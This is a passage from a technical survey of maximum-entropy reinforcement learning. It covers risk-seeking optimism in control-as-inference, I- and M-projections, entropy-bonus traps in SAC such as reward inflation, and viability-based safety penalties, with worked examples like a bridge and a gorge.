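Let $p^*(\tau)$ be the trajectory distribution conditioned on success, at a temperature of 1. Each trajectory's probability under $p^*$ is the probability of its transitions times the exponential of its total reward, divided by a constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities add up to one. Structured variational inference replaces a distribution such as $p^*$ with the closest member of a simpler family. Levine's family contains only the distributions $q(\tau)$ that an agent could produce by following some policy $\pi$ under the nominal transitions.

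"Closest" means having the smallest divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q,p^*)$. The transition probabilities appear in both distributions, so they cancel in the ratio $q/p^*$, leaving

$$\mathrm{KL}(q,p^*) = \log Z - E_q\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the average of $-\log \pi$ is the entropy of the actions. Minimizing the divergence therefore maximizes expected reward plus entropy, which is the MaxEnt objective.

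The solution works backwards from the last step, where the policy has to maximize $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,[r(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)]$. With $V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp r(s,a)$, this sum equals

$$V(s) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\ \exp(r(s,\cdot) - V(s))\big).$$

The divergence vanishes when $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(r(s,a) - V(s))$, and $V(s)$ remains. One step earlier, the future adds the expected value of $V(s')$, and the expectation uses the nominal transitions because $q$ has no others. So the same algebra applies with

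$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)}[V(s')]$$

in place of the reward, and it yields the softmax policy. The logarithm of an expected exponential never appears, because it came from choosing the best imagined transitions and there is no longer anything to choose.

$Q$ for the bridge is now −10 instead of −0.69. The softmax gives the bridge a probability of $\exp(-10)/(\exp(-10)+\exp(-3))$, or 0.09%. When the bridge has ten planks that each have a 10% chance of giving way, the exact posterior policy takes the bridge on 87% of trips, while the fixed-transition policy takes it on fewer than one in 20,000.

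The divergence cannot be negative, so the MaxEnt objective cannot exceed $\log Z$, which is the log-probability of success apart from a constant. For the bridge, $\log Z$ is −0.60 and the best fixed-transition policy reaches −3.00. This gap is deliberate, since the agent could close it only by controlling the planks, whereas in most applications of variational inference it would be an approximation error.

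Levine points out that the same method works with other restrictions on the policy. The designer can require the action probabilities to come from a particular neural network, or give the policy only part of the state as input.

The correction removes the optimism about chance, but the policy is still risk-neutral. The size of the penalty for falling matters again, but only in proportion to the probability of falling. If the penalty were 2,000 and the chance of slipping one in a thousand, the expected penalty for crossing would be 2 and the policy would cross on 73% of trips. The policy also still relies on the nominal model, because the transition probabilities are fixed at whatever the agent believes. With a nominal slip probability of 0.05 and a true one of 0.30, it crosses on 88% of trips and falls on 26%. The entropy bonus is still part of the objective, and it alone accounts for the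 27% of trips that go over the bridge at $e = 0.20$.

### The direction of the approximation

Holding the transitions fixed works only with the right direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. Levine minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(q,p^*)$, the I-projection, which averages over what the agent would actually do. An agent that takes this bridge falls half the time, whereas $p^*$ gives the trajectory "bridge, then gorge" a probability of about two in a billion. This mismatch makes the divergence large, and the agent can prevent it only by avoiding the bridge.

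The M-projection instead minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(p^*,q)$, which averages over successful trajectories. Falls are rare among these, so they have little effect on the result, even though $q$ still contains the real transitions. The minimizing $q$ gives each action the same frequency as $p^*$ does, which results in 91% again. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, credit Lefebvre with the general result that the M-projection recovers the exact posterior policy.

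The difference grows when an algorithm repeats the inference, starting each round from the previous round's policy. For a single decision at a temperature of 1, each round of I-projection multiplies an action's probability by the exponential of its expected return, while each round of M-projection multiplies it by the expected exponential of the return. The table starts with equal probabilities for the routes and sets $e = 0.20$, where the road is better by 1.

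| Rounds | Probability of the bridge, I-projection | Probability of the bridge, M-projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 94% |
| 2 | 12% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 5% | 99.98% |
| 10 | 0.005% | practically 100% |

Bhole and colleagues credit Rawlik and colleagues with showing that repeated I-projections converge to the ordinary risk-neutral optimum, and Lefebvre with showing that repeated M-projections converge to a risk-seeking one. The entropy bonus disappears from the I-projection's limit because each round penalizes only the distance from the previous policy. Keeping that policy carries no penalty, so a round can never lower the expected return. The temperature affects only the speed of convergence, so the same progress takes five times as many rounds at a temperature of 5 as at a temperature of 1.

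Under the M-projection, the temperature $\alpha$ also determines which policy repeated rounds converge to. That policy maximizes $\alpha \log E[\exp(R/\alpha)]$, where $R$ is the return, and makes success, as the optimality variables define it, most probable. More rounds make the policy more deterministic but don't correct the weight it gives to lucky outcomes.

Bhole and colleagues bring these cases together in one problem with separate penalties for changing the policy and changing the transitions. With rewards instead of costs, the optimistic version is

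$$\max_{\pi,\,\tilde p}\; E\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p,p)\Big],$$

where $\rho$ is a baseline policy, $\tilde p$ stands for the imagined transitions, and the divergences apply at each step. With a uniform baseline, the middle term is the entropy bonus apart from a constant. Setting $\lambda = 1/\alpha$ gives the exact posterior policy, and letting $\lambda$ shrink to zero makes imagined luck infinitely expensive, which gives the fixed-transition policy. (A risk parameter $\eta$ that is positive for caution would be $-\lambda$.) In the exact posterior, a single temperature controlled both the optimism and the randomness of the actions. With two penalties, a designer can set them independently.

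Separate penalties have a computational price. When $\lambda = 1/\alpha$, the quantity $z(s) = \exp(V(s)/\alpha)$ satisfies a linear equation:

$$z(s) = \sum_a \rho(a \mid s)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,a)}{\alpha}\Big) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, z(s').$$

An agent can estimate $z$ by simulating many trajectories of the baseline policy in parallel. It can also add up the solutions for several simple goals to get the solution for a combined one. Bhole and colleagues find that both methods require the two penalties to match. The fixed-transition backup averages $V = \alpha \log z$, so it is not linear in $z$. When outcomes are random, the convenient computation therefore comes with optimism, which may help explain why optimism recurs in practical algorithms.

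### Optimism in approximate input inference

One such algorithm is input inference for control (I2C), introduced in *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues, 2021). It treats an agent's control inputs as unknown quantities in a time series and estimates them by smoothing, which engineers also use to reconstruct a vehicle's path from noisy sensor readings. I2C uses the desired trajectory in place of sensor readings, and a high cost for missing it corresponds to a very precise reading. In each round, a forward pass simulates the current controller and a backward pass pulls the trajectory towards the target. The resulting controller is the starting point for the next round.

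I2C approximates every distribution by a Gaussian, which makes the optimism visible in a formula. Suppose the cost of being away from the target grows with the square of the distance, with steepness $P$, and that noise of variance $\Sigma$ disturbs the next state. In ordinary expected-cost control, noise adds the same amount to the cost wherever the agent steers, so the steepness remains $P$. A risk-seeking controller with parameter $\sigma > 0$ instead plans with

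$$P' = \frac{P}{1 + \sigma P\,\Sigma}.$$

With $P = \sigma = 1$ and $\Sigma = 3$, the steepness falls from 1 to 0.25. The controller behaves as if noise made missing the target matter less, since it might carry the system there anyway. Watson and colleagues show that the noise variance enters the smoothing calculation in the same place. With deterministic dynamics and an uninformative prior, the extra term vanishes and they recover the standard value update.

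Watson and Peters (2021), in *Advancing Trajectory Optimization with Approximate Inference*, present risk-seeking as a strength. Their solver uses an adaptive form of it to explore, which helps in nonlinear problems where a cautious search could stall. This is reasonable while the trajectories are only simulated, but a controller that remains equally risk-seeking on a real machine can do damage.

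Their experiments hint at the effect on performance. On two noisy tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, they compared I2C with and without the noise in its planning model. The version shown here uses feedback near the planned path and falls back on the planned inputs further away. The ranges span the 10th to 90th percentiles of cost, in thousands, over 100 trials.

| Task | Noise in the model | No noise in the model |
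|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 13.46–21.53 | 12.81–17.11 |
| Cart and pole | 85.06–87.43 | 81.83–83.87 |

Ignoring the noise gave better results even though the system was noisy. One possible reason is that a model without noise has no lucky outcomes to rely on. That can't be the whole explanation, because with a controller that always used feedback, including the noise gave much better results on the cart and pole (93.53–95.71, against 121.89–123.88 without it, where lower is better).

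The Gaussian approximation also prevents I2C from representing two separate routes at once, such as the bridge and the road, because a Gaussian has a single peak. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that I2C settles on one solution.

### Cancelling the optimism in advance

Levine calls the fixed-transition derivation somewhat unsatisfying because it departs from the standard procedure of writing down a probabilistic model and conditioning on evidence. Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian inference approach for entropy regularized reinforcement learning with stochastic dynamics*, follow the standard procedure but change the problem it is applied to. Conditioning on success shifts the transition probabilities towards good outcomes by a known factor, so they start with probabilities that are too pessimistic by the same factor. Conditioning then gives the true transition probabilities.

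With $\beta = 1/\alpha$, the altered transitions and rewards are

$$p_b(s' \mid s,a) \propto p(s' \mid s,a)\exp(-\beta V(s')), \qquad r_b(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p,p_b).$$

The added reward compensates for the harsher transitions, so an action with uncertain outcomes does not look worse than it is. In the bridge example at $e = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the altered bridge is safe only about twice in a billion crossings, but stepping onto it earns a bonus of 9.31. The road involves no chance, so it stays as it was. The optimistic backup for the altered bridge is then

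$$9.31 + \log\big(p_b(\text{home})\cdot 1 + p_b(\text{gorge})\cdot \exp(-20)\big) = 9.31 - 19.31 = -10,$$

which is the true expected return. The two terms inside the logarithm are equal, so after conditioning the agent again expects to fall half the time. Ordinary Bayesian inference on this strange bridge gives the same 0.1% as Levine's method.

The altered problem depends on $V$, which is part of the solution, so Arriojas and colleagues iterate. They start with the unaltered problem, whose solution is the optimistic agent, and use its values to alter the transitions and rewards. They then solve the altered problem and repeat until the divergence between the inferred and real transitions is tiny for every state and action. In each round they also subtract the largest altered reward from all of them, because rewards cannot be positive when optimality variables are used.

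Arriojas and colleagues mainly illustrate this with a windy cliff. In the windy cells, the wind may push the agent left (35%), down (35%) or not at all (30%). The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step and 5 for a fall, which returns it to the start. Unlike the corrected agent, the optimistic agent badly underestimates how often it will fall. Because a fall only sends the agent back, the cliff is not strictly a trap state, and the example probably understates the harm optimism can do. In a second maze, the method's solution agreed with standard value and policy iteration. They also built a model-free version that learns from a single dataset recorded from an agent acting at random.

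The method can also target transitions that differ from its original ones. In one test, the "up" action stopped working and the agent found a route that let the wind carry it. This addresses transition mismatch only when someone can specify the new transitions, which is usually difficult.

Arriojas and colleagues have no proof that the iteration converges, although it did in their tests, and they leave large continuous problems to future work. Anyone who can compute $E[V(s')]$ directly gets the same policy with less effort. The method's value is mainly conceptual, because it shows that exact conditioning can produce a policy suited to the true transition probabilities if the model is suitably distorted first. The method could also help someone who already has a fast solver for the unconstrained problem.

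### Four types of inference and their entropy terms

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues ask which type of inference corresponds to planning. They write each candidate as the maximum over trajectory distributions $q$ of

$$E_q[R] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(E_q\Big[\log p(s_1) + \sum_t \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\Big] + H(q)\Big),$$

where $R$ is the return. Only the entropy term $H(q)$ differs between types. All of them count the entropy of the starting state except MAP (maximum a posteriori) inference, which counts none. The table lists what each adds per step, together with its score for the bridge example at $e = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$.

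| Type of inference | What it computes | Entropy counted per step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | A sum over all trajectories | Next state and action, given the state | −0.60 |
| Planning | The best policy | Next state, given the state and action | −0.69 |
| Marginal MAP | The best fixed list of actions | As for marginal, minus the entropy of the action on its own | −0.69 |
| MAP | The most probable single trajectory | None | −0.69 |
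| Marginal with a uniform action prior | An average over random actions | As for marginal, minus the log of the number of actions | −1.29 |

The scores illustrate a general ordering. Marginal inference always scores at least as high as planning, planning at least as high as marginal MAP, and marginal MAP at least as high as both MAP and marginal inference with a uniform prior. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues conclude that marginal MAP should be the best of the familiar types of inference for planning. But it is also the hardest to compute, even for a simple chain of states.

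Every score in the table is far above −3, the best expected return that the agent can really achieve. This includes the planning type, because with its entropy term the objective becomes

$$E_q[R] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{imagined transitions},\ \text{real transitions}),$$

with the divergence summed over the steps. The agent can still buy luck at a price of $1/\lambda$. Planning inference thus drops the entropy bonus and keeps the optimism, whereas Levine's correction does the reverse. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues state openly that their objective is risk-seeking for positive $\lambda$ and becomes neutral only as $\lambda$ goes to zero, when it turns into a standard linear program for the best expected return. At $\lambda = 1$ it takes the bridge every time. To prefer the road, it needs $\lambda$ below about 0.23 when $e = 0.5$, and below about 0.036 when $e = 0.20$.

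If transitions are deterministic, every type of inference must use the real ones, since any other choice has an infinite penalty. MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference then have the same optimum, but their optima can differ when transitions are random. MAP compares individual trajectories, so it penalizes an action for having varied outcomes even if the variation doesn't matter. If the weather on the road could take 100 equally likely forms, none of which affected the trip, each road trajectory would lose $\log 100$ and the road's score would fall from −3 to −7.6. Marginal MAP adds up the trajectories correctly but fixes the actions in advance, so it undervalues situations where the agent could respond to what happens.

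An experiment shows how much reward this can lose. An agent must be at a goal location at the end of seven time steps. At the highest setting of a control knob, it can move from anywhere else to the goal in one step, but the right move depends on where it is. Turning the knob down makes any move more likely to lead to the goal, and at the lowest setting every move works. The reward is 1 if the knob is still at its highest setting at the end and 0.33 otherwise. Value belief propagation (VBP), an approximate algorithm for planning inference, left the knob at its highest setting and earned 1. A marginal-MAP planner spent its first five moves turning the knob all the way down and earned 0.33, even though it replanned at every step. Perfect MAP inference would average about 0.13.

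Here the marginal-MAP planner was too cautious because it did not account for the agent's ability to react. The familiar types of inference can therefore undervalue that ability and overvalue luck.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues then generated 5,000 small random problems with four time steps and a controlled amount of randomness, measured as the entropy of the transitions on a scale from 0 to 1. In highly random problems, VBP estimated the best achievable score more accurately and chose better next actions than exact versions of the familiar types of inference. With little randomness, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better, because VBP's approximations hurt its results more than the choice of inference type hurt theirs.

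However, these problems cannot show whether a planner is risk-seeking. The only reward is 1 or 0 at the last step, so the expected exponential of the return increases with the probability of success, and the best policy is the same for every $\lambda$. The experiment tests whether a planner adds up outcomes correctly and accounts for being able to react to them, but not whether it would risk a large loss for a small gain.

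The larger test used six domains from the 2011 International Probabilistic Planning Competition, with ten problems each, 40 steps per episode and 30 simulations per problem. VBP was competitive with the best existing methods in the four domains with a randomness below 0.05. In the other two, Game of Life (0.18) and SysAdmin (0.23), it clearly beat SOGBOFA-LC, a marginal-MAP planner from the family that finished second in the 2018 competition. None of the six was random enough to reach the range where VBP had dominated on the small problems.

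The competing marginal and marginal-MAP planners already added rewards in the ordinary way, with $\lambda = 0$. VBP used $\lambda = 0.3$, after rescaling the rewards to a range of 1, because values closer to zero made it harder to converge. On the bridge, where returns range over 20, this would correspond to $\lambda = 0.015$. A planner with that setting would keep crossing until $e$ reached 0.17 instead of 0.15, so the remaining optimism is small. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also repeated the competition tasks with a version that removes the optimism exactly and keeps a small entropy bonus, and the results were similar. This version extends Levine's fixed-transition recursion to problems whose states have many interacting parts, where listing every state would be impossible.

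## When the entropy bonus draws a policy into dead ends, and when it keeps it away

The entropy bonus can outweigh the task reward over a long episode, even with the transitions held fixed. This can happen even in a deterministic world that the agent models perfectly.

### Entropy collected in a trap

Suppose that falling into the gorge does not end the episode. The agent lies at the bottom with $n$ moves to choose from, none of which changes anything or earns any reward. Since all moves are equally good, the MaxEnt policy picks among them at random. The sum of future bonuses is now endless, so the discount factor $\gamma$ has to come back into the formulas, and the soft value of the gorge satisfies

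$$V = \alpha \log n + \gamma V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{\alpha \log n}{1-\gamma}.$$

With four moves, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 1$, this comes to about 139. A path with only one safe action at each step earns no entropy, however long it is, because the agent must always take that action to stay on it.

Now suppose the bridge is perfectly safe ($e = 0$) and the agent can choose to jump off it. An ordinary planner would never jump. Whether a MaxEnt policy would jump depends on what happens afterwards. The table uses a temperature of 1 and counts values from the moment of arrival. Wherever the episode continues, the agent has four useless moves.

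| At home, the episode | In the gorge, the episode | Soft value of home | Soft value of gorge | Probability of jumping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ends | ends | 0 | −20 | 2 in a billion |
| continues | continues | 139 | 119 | 2 in a billion |
| continues | ends | 139 | −20 | practically 0 |
| ends | continues | 0 | 119 | practically 100% |

The last row describes an easy mistake, in which the task ends on success but a robot that has fallen over lies there until time runs out. The switch is also abrupt. The agent jumps on 1.4% of trips at a temperature of 0.14 and on 99.5% at 0.15, because the bonus available in the gorge passes 20 between those temperatures.

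The bonus counts choices whether or not they affect what happens next. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, propose rewarding the entropy of the next state instead, which would be zero in the gorge because every move leads to the same place. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) studies agents that have no external reward and seek only varied actions and states. These agents avoid death, but a dead agent in that model has only one action, "stay". If it had four useless actions, a plain action-entropy bonus would give it a reward of 139 for dying.

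### Whether failure ends the episode

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call this distortion "reward inflation" because the bonus raises the reward of every step before an episode ends and of none after it. In their smallest example, a chain of five positions, the agent loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the right-hand end, which finishes the episode. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and only the top tenth of that range moves it right. At a temperature of 0.2, acting at random earns a bonus of 0.14 per step, so the agent gains a net 0.09 for each step it doesn't finish. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the standard MaxEnt algorithm, made almost no progress with this temperature fixed. When it could adjust the temperature, it learned the task, but more slowly than versions without the inflated reward.

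Ending the episode on failure removes the incentive to jump into the gorge, but it can create another dead end. In a simulated walking task, a two-legged robot receives a reward of up to 300 for covering the whole course, and a fall subtracts 100 and ends the episode. Yu and colleagues found that a robot trained with SAC did the splits. It could not fall from that position, so it stayed there and collected the entropy bonus until the time limit. The behaviour began after about a million training steps. By two million, the bonus was very small, but the robot had still not fully recovered.

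They tested two remedies. SACLite leaves future entropy out of the value estimates and keeps the bonus only for the current choice, so the gorge is worth −20 again. SACZero subtracts a running average from the entropy reward. Both quickly got the robot out of the splits. On a larger set of tasks, SACLite usually did as well as SAC or better. It did clearly better on some robot-arm tasks and about the same on four standard locomotion tasks.

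In theory, the inflation should disappear when there is no final state, and all three methods did learn an endless version of the chain. But a constant bonus cancels only if every state offers about the same entropy, and walking along a ledge forever offers a different amount from staying in a gorge forever.

The entropy of continuous actions can be negative. A uniform choice over an interval of width $w$ has entropy $\log w$, which is 0.69 for a width of 2, zero for a width of 1 and −2.3 for a width of 0.1. When the entropy is negative, each further step lowers the agent's return, which reverses the incentive. Yu and colleagues note that the agent then tends to end the task early, even if it would do better to stay alive. The sign depends on the units. Measuring a motor's torque in units ten times as large subtracts $\log 10$ from the entropy of every step. This change cancels when comparing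 two endless routes, but not when comparing an endless route with one that stops.

In practice the entropy is often negative. SAC usually adjusts its temperature until the average entropy meets a target, and the common default target is minus the number of action dimensions, according to *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A robot with eight joints would then lose about $8\alpha$ per step late in training, and if falling over ended the episode, it would avoid further losses by falling.

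Zhan and colleagues also object to using a single entropy target for every step, because it requires the same randomness in all situations. They estimate future reward and future entropy separately and set a budget for the entropy of the whole trajectory. Future entropy still affects the choice of actions, so a trap can still attract the agent, but if the agent collected too much entropy there, it would exceed the budget and the temperature would fall. For two simulated robots that fall easily when they act too randomly, they set the budget twenty times more negative than the default. Taken literally, this is the entropy of a uniform choice over an interval about two billionths of a unit wide, which is almost no randomness. Their method scored 12,542 on the Humanoid task, against 10,829 for the algorithm it extends, and the low randomness may explain part of the gain.

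### A narrow route to success and a wide one to failure

The entropy bonus can mislead a policy even when episodes are finite. In the toy problem from *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025), each episode ends after two choices. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state, the agent picks again and gets a reward of 1 if the number is between −0.1 and 0.1, but −20 otherwise. In the bad state, it gets −1 whatever it does. The best plan is to go to the good state and pick 0, for a reward of 1.

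With continuous actions, the sum in the soft value becomes an integral, so each outcome counts in proportion to the width of the interval that leads to it. At a temperature of 1,

$$V(\text{good}) = \log\big(0.2\,\exp(1) + 1.8\,\exp(-20)\big) \approx -0.61,$$
$$V(\text{bad}) = \log\big(2\exp(-1)\big) \approx -0.31.$$

Discounting by 0.99 changes these to −0.603 and −0.304. The bad state has the higher soft value, so the exact MaxEnt policy goes there on 57% of runs and averages about −0.15. SAC did much worse. Its policy is a bell curve whose peak settled in the middle of the wrong half, and almost every run ended at −1. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, was run without an entropy bonus and learned the right choice.

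The penalty of −20 has almost no influence on this result. The policy in the good state practically never misses the narrow interval, and a penalty of −2,000 would leave the soft value essentially unchanged. What counts is how narrow the interval is. If its width is $w$, the good state is worth about $1 + \alpha\log w$ and the bad one $-1 + \alpha \log 2$, so the policy prefers the good state only when

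$$\alpha \log\frac{2}{w} < 2.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the interval would have to be wider than 0.27. With the interval at 0.2, any temperature below 0.87 would be low enough. The entropy bonus therefore does no harm in this example at a temperature of 0.2, the fixed temperature SAC used in the paper's robot experiments. Zhang and colleagues point out that multiplying all the rewards by the temperature brings the problem back.

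### The bifurcation theorem

Zhang and colleagues generalize the toy problem with a construction they call the entropic bifurcation extension. Take any decision process with continuous actions and choose a state $s$ to target. In front of each state $s'$ that can follow $s$, insert a new state. There the actions split into two intervals: those in the first lead on to $s'$, and those in the second lead to a new final state. If the intervals have widths $w_1$ and $w_2$ and their actions have soft values $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, the inserted state is worth

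$$\alpha \log\big(w_1 \exp(Q_1/\alpha) + w_2 \exp(Q_2/\alpha)\big).$$

A designer can give this expression any value by choosing the two widths and the reward in the final state. Narrowing the first interval makes a good successor look poor, and a wide range of actions that lead nowhere makes a poor successor look good. A small reward for going on to $s'$ offsets the extra step, so an ordinary planner behaves as before.

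The theorem states that the MaxEnt policy at $s$ can be made to follow any distribution over actions without changing the policy in any other original state. Applying the construction to every state at once gives a problem in which the MaxEnt policy's return is as low as that of the worst policy in the original problem, while the best achievable return is unchanged. More training data would not help, because a MaxEnt method converges to this policy.

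"Any distribution" excludes those that give different probabilities to two actions with the same reward and the same next state. Such actions pass through the same inserted state, so they get the same probability whatever the designer does. The result holds in full only where different actions lead to different states, which is common in continuous control.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show how often real tasks resemble the one built in its proof. The proof also fixes the temperature first and then builds a trap for it. In practice, the task is given first and the temperature can be chosen afterwards, and a low enough temperature brings the MaxEnt policy close to an ordinary optimum.

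### Soft and plain values in robot control

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC and PPO on six simulated tasks to see whether real tasks have this structure. PPO did better on the three with the most demanding dynamics: keeping a fast vehicle on a curved track, flying a quadrotor along a line by setting the speed of each rotor, and walking with a four-legged robot. When they simplified the quadrotor so that the agent controlled only thrust and pitch, SAC learned that task too.

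Their main evidence comes from "plain" values, which they trained on the same data as SAC's soft values but without the entropy term. At a moment when the vehicle was about to leave the track, the soft values were highest for an action that took it further off. The plain values were high only in a small region of actions that braked and steered back, which included PPO's action. SAC's data were therefore enough to find the right action.

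SAC did better on the other three tasks, for a related reason. In one, a wall blocks the agent's way to its goal. PPO moved straight towards the goal, stopped at the wall and gradually lost the randomness it needed to find a way around, while the bonus drew SAC towards the ends of the wall. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, SAC took a risky lean forward that had a lower plain value than the alternatives at the time. The lean made higher rewards possible, and SAC went on to learn the task.

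Zhang and colleagues then built SAC-AdaEnt, which chooses between the two estimates in each state. It samples several actions, lists their soft values and their plain values, and measures how similar the two lists are. If the similarity falls below a threshold, it updates the policy with the plain values, as SACLite does in every state. The table gives average returns, where higher is better, with standard deviations.

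| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, temperature 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

Adjusting one temperature for all states improved performance on the vehicle but worsened it on the quadrotor, whereas SAC-AdaEnt improved both. The vehicle results vary too much for firm conclusions, however. On Hopper, SAC-AdaEnt performed slightly worse, and the results became much more variable.

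Zhang and colleagues present SAC-AdaEnt as a test of their explanation, not as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two lists of values across the whole range of actions is unrealistic with many action dimensions. Another weakness is that the similarity measure, the cosine of the angle between the two lists, changes when a constant is added to every value. In the toy problem, the cosine for one action from each half is about −0.3, which would reveal the conflict. Adding 100 to every value raises it above 0.9999, although the two lists still rank the actions in opposite orders.

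SAC can fail on difficult robots for reasons other than entropy. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) traces its trouble with legged robots to badly calibrated early exploration, mishandling of episodes cut short by a time limit, and slow spread of reward information on rough ground. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) stabilizes a fast version of SAC and trains controllers for all of a humanoid's joints, and *FastDSAC* (2026) runs MaxEnt policies on a real humanoid. PPO does not always do better on tasks that demand precision. In *PPO vs. SAC*, Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu (2026) had two simulated robot arms reach and align with separate targets in a deterministic world. SAC succeeded 78.6% of the time and PPO 7.4%. This time PPO loitered, collecting the small rewards meant to guide it towards the target without completing the task.

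### Fences and viable actions

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that the entropy bonus keeps a policy away from danger. They start from the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A car moving too fast to stop before a wall is outside the kernel even before it crashes. An action is viable if it keeps the agent inside the kernel.

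A policy that never fails can choose only among viable actions, so its entropy in a state is at most the logarithm of their number. Its total future entropy therefore reflects how many viable actions it will have later. Maximizing that total steers the agent away from states with few viable actions and from states that lead there.

They illustrate this on a grid with a cliff along part of the bottom edge and a target column on the right. Each step outside the target gives a reward of −1. In the "fenced" version, moves over the edge are unavailable, so the agent cannot fall. Next to the cliff it has three moves instead of four, which lowers the largest possible bonus from $1.39\alpha$ to $1.10\alpha$ per step. This difference alone pushes the most likely path away from the edge, and pushes it further as the temperature rises. Over three cells beside the cliff, the difference adds up to $0.86\alpha$.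 At a temperature of 1, this is slightly less than the reward lost by taking one extra step. At a temperature of 4, it is more than the reward lost by taking three.

Older work on cliff walking found similar caution. SARSA keeps its distance from the edge because it counts the falls that its own random moves cause. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) introduced G-learning in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*. G-learning penalizes the agent for departing from a uniform choice of actions and lowers the penalty as data accumulate. Near the edge the agent has to rule out the downward move, so it incurs this penalty at every step. In their test G-learning avoided the cliff even better than a variant of SARSA did. The caution is meant to be temporary, since G-learning turns into ordinary Q-learning as the penalty disappears. In this test the penalty fell so slowly that the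 equivalent temperature was still 4 after 250,000 updates. At that point the penalty for ruling out the downward move was at least 1.15 per step next to the edge, more than the penalty for the step itself.

The penalty in G-learning equals $\log n$ minus the entropy, so it differs from the entropy bonus only by a constant per step. That constant matters when episodes can end. A uniform choice has no penalty, so lying in the gorge no longer adds a bonus of 139. But an endless path with only one safe action at each step has a total penalty of 139 at a temperature of 1, and an agent could avoid that penalty by ending the episode, even through failure.

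### Penalties that grow with the temperature

Real environments rarely block the actions that lead to failure, so designers usually penalize failure instead. Without an entropy bonus, a large enough finite penalty can give the same solutions as forbidding failure, and *Safe Value Functions* (2021) studies when this holds. With the bonus, no finite penalty gives exactly the same policy as forbidding failure, because the softmax gives every action some probability. Massiani and colleagues prove a weaker result for deterministic worlds with finitely many states and actions. For any positive temperature and any tolerance, every penalty above some threshold keeps the probability of each unviable action below the tolerance and brings the policy as close as desired to the one obtained by forbidding failure.

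The proof compares two bounds. An unviable action has a soft value of at most $A + \alpha B - pC$, where $p$ is the penalty, $\alpha B$ allows for all the entropy the agent might still collect after failing, and $C > 0$ allows for the delay before the penalty arrives. A viable action is worth at least some constant $D$, whatever the penalty and temperature. The softmax then keeps the probability of the unviable action below $\delta$ if

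$$p > \frac{A-D}{C} + \alpha\,\frac{B + \log(1/\delta)}{C}.$$

The required penalty grows in proportion to the temperature because a higher temperature makes entropy after failure more valuable and makes the softmax less sensitive to differences in value. In the last row of the table on jumping, keeping the probability of a jump at or below 1% requires a penalty of about $143\alpha$. Of this, $139\alpha$ offsets the entropy bonus in the gorge, and the rest makes jumping rare. The penalty of 20 is too small even at a temperature of 0.2, which requires about 29.

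Late penalties have to be larger still. If the agent passes the point of no return 20 steps before it crashes and $\gamma = 0.95$, discounting reduces the penalty to 36% of its size. Massiani and colleagues suggest penalizing unviable states earlier where possible, since very large penalties can make neural network training unstable.

They also show that ending the episode at failure adds a penalty, because the agent loses all the entropy bonus it could have collected later. This loss grows with the temperature if the entropy is positive.

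### Tests under action noise

Massiani and colleagues tested whether keeping a distance from danger helps when something disturbs the agent's actions. This is a separate question from whether the entropy bonus keeps the return high when transitions change. They trained SAC without disturbances at several fixed temperatures. Then they took each policy's mode, which is its most likely action in every state, and added random noise to those actions.

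In the first task, a pendulum starts upright and gets more reward the closer it leans to 40 degrees, an angle from which the motor is too weak to recover. Passing 90 degrees brings a penalty of 90 and ends the episode. At higher temperatures, the pendulum stayed closer to upright and received less reward. The second task was Hopper, with a penalty of 500 for leaving a healthy posture (one of the paper's tables gives 300). The next table shows how often the policies avoided failure, averaged over 25 training runs with 100 test episodes each. It lists noise as a fraction of the largest action the motors allow.

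| Temperature | Pendulum, noise 50% | Pendulum, noise 100% | Hopper, noise 50% | Hopper, noise 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 83% | 48% |

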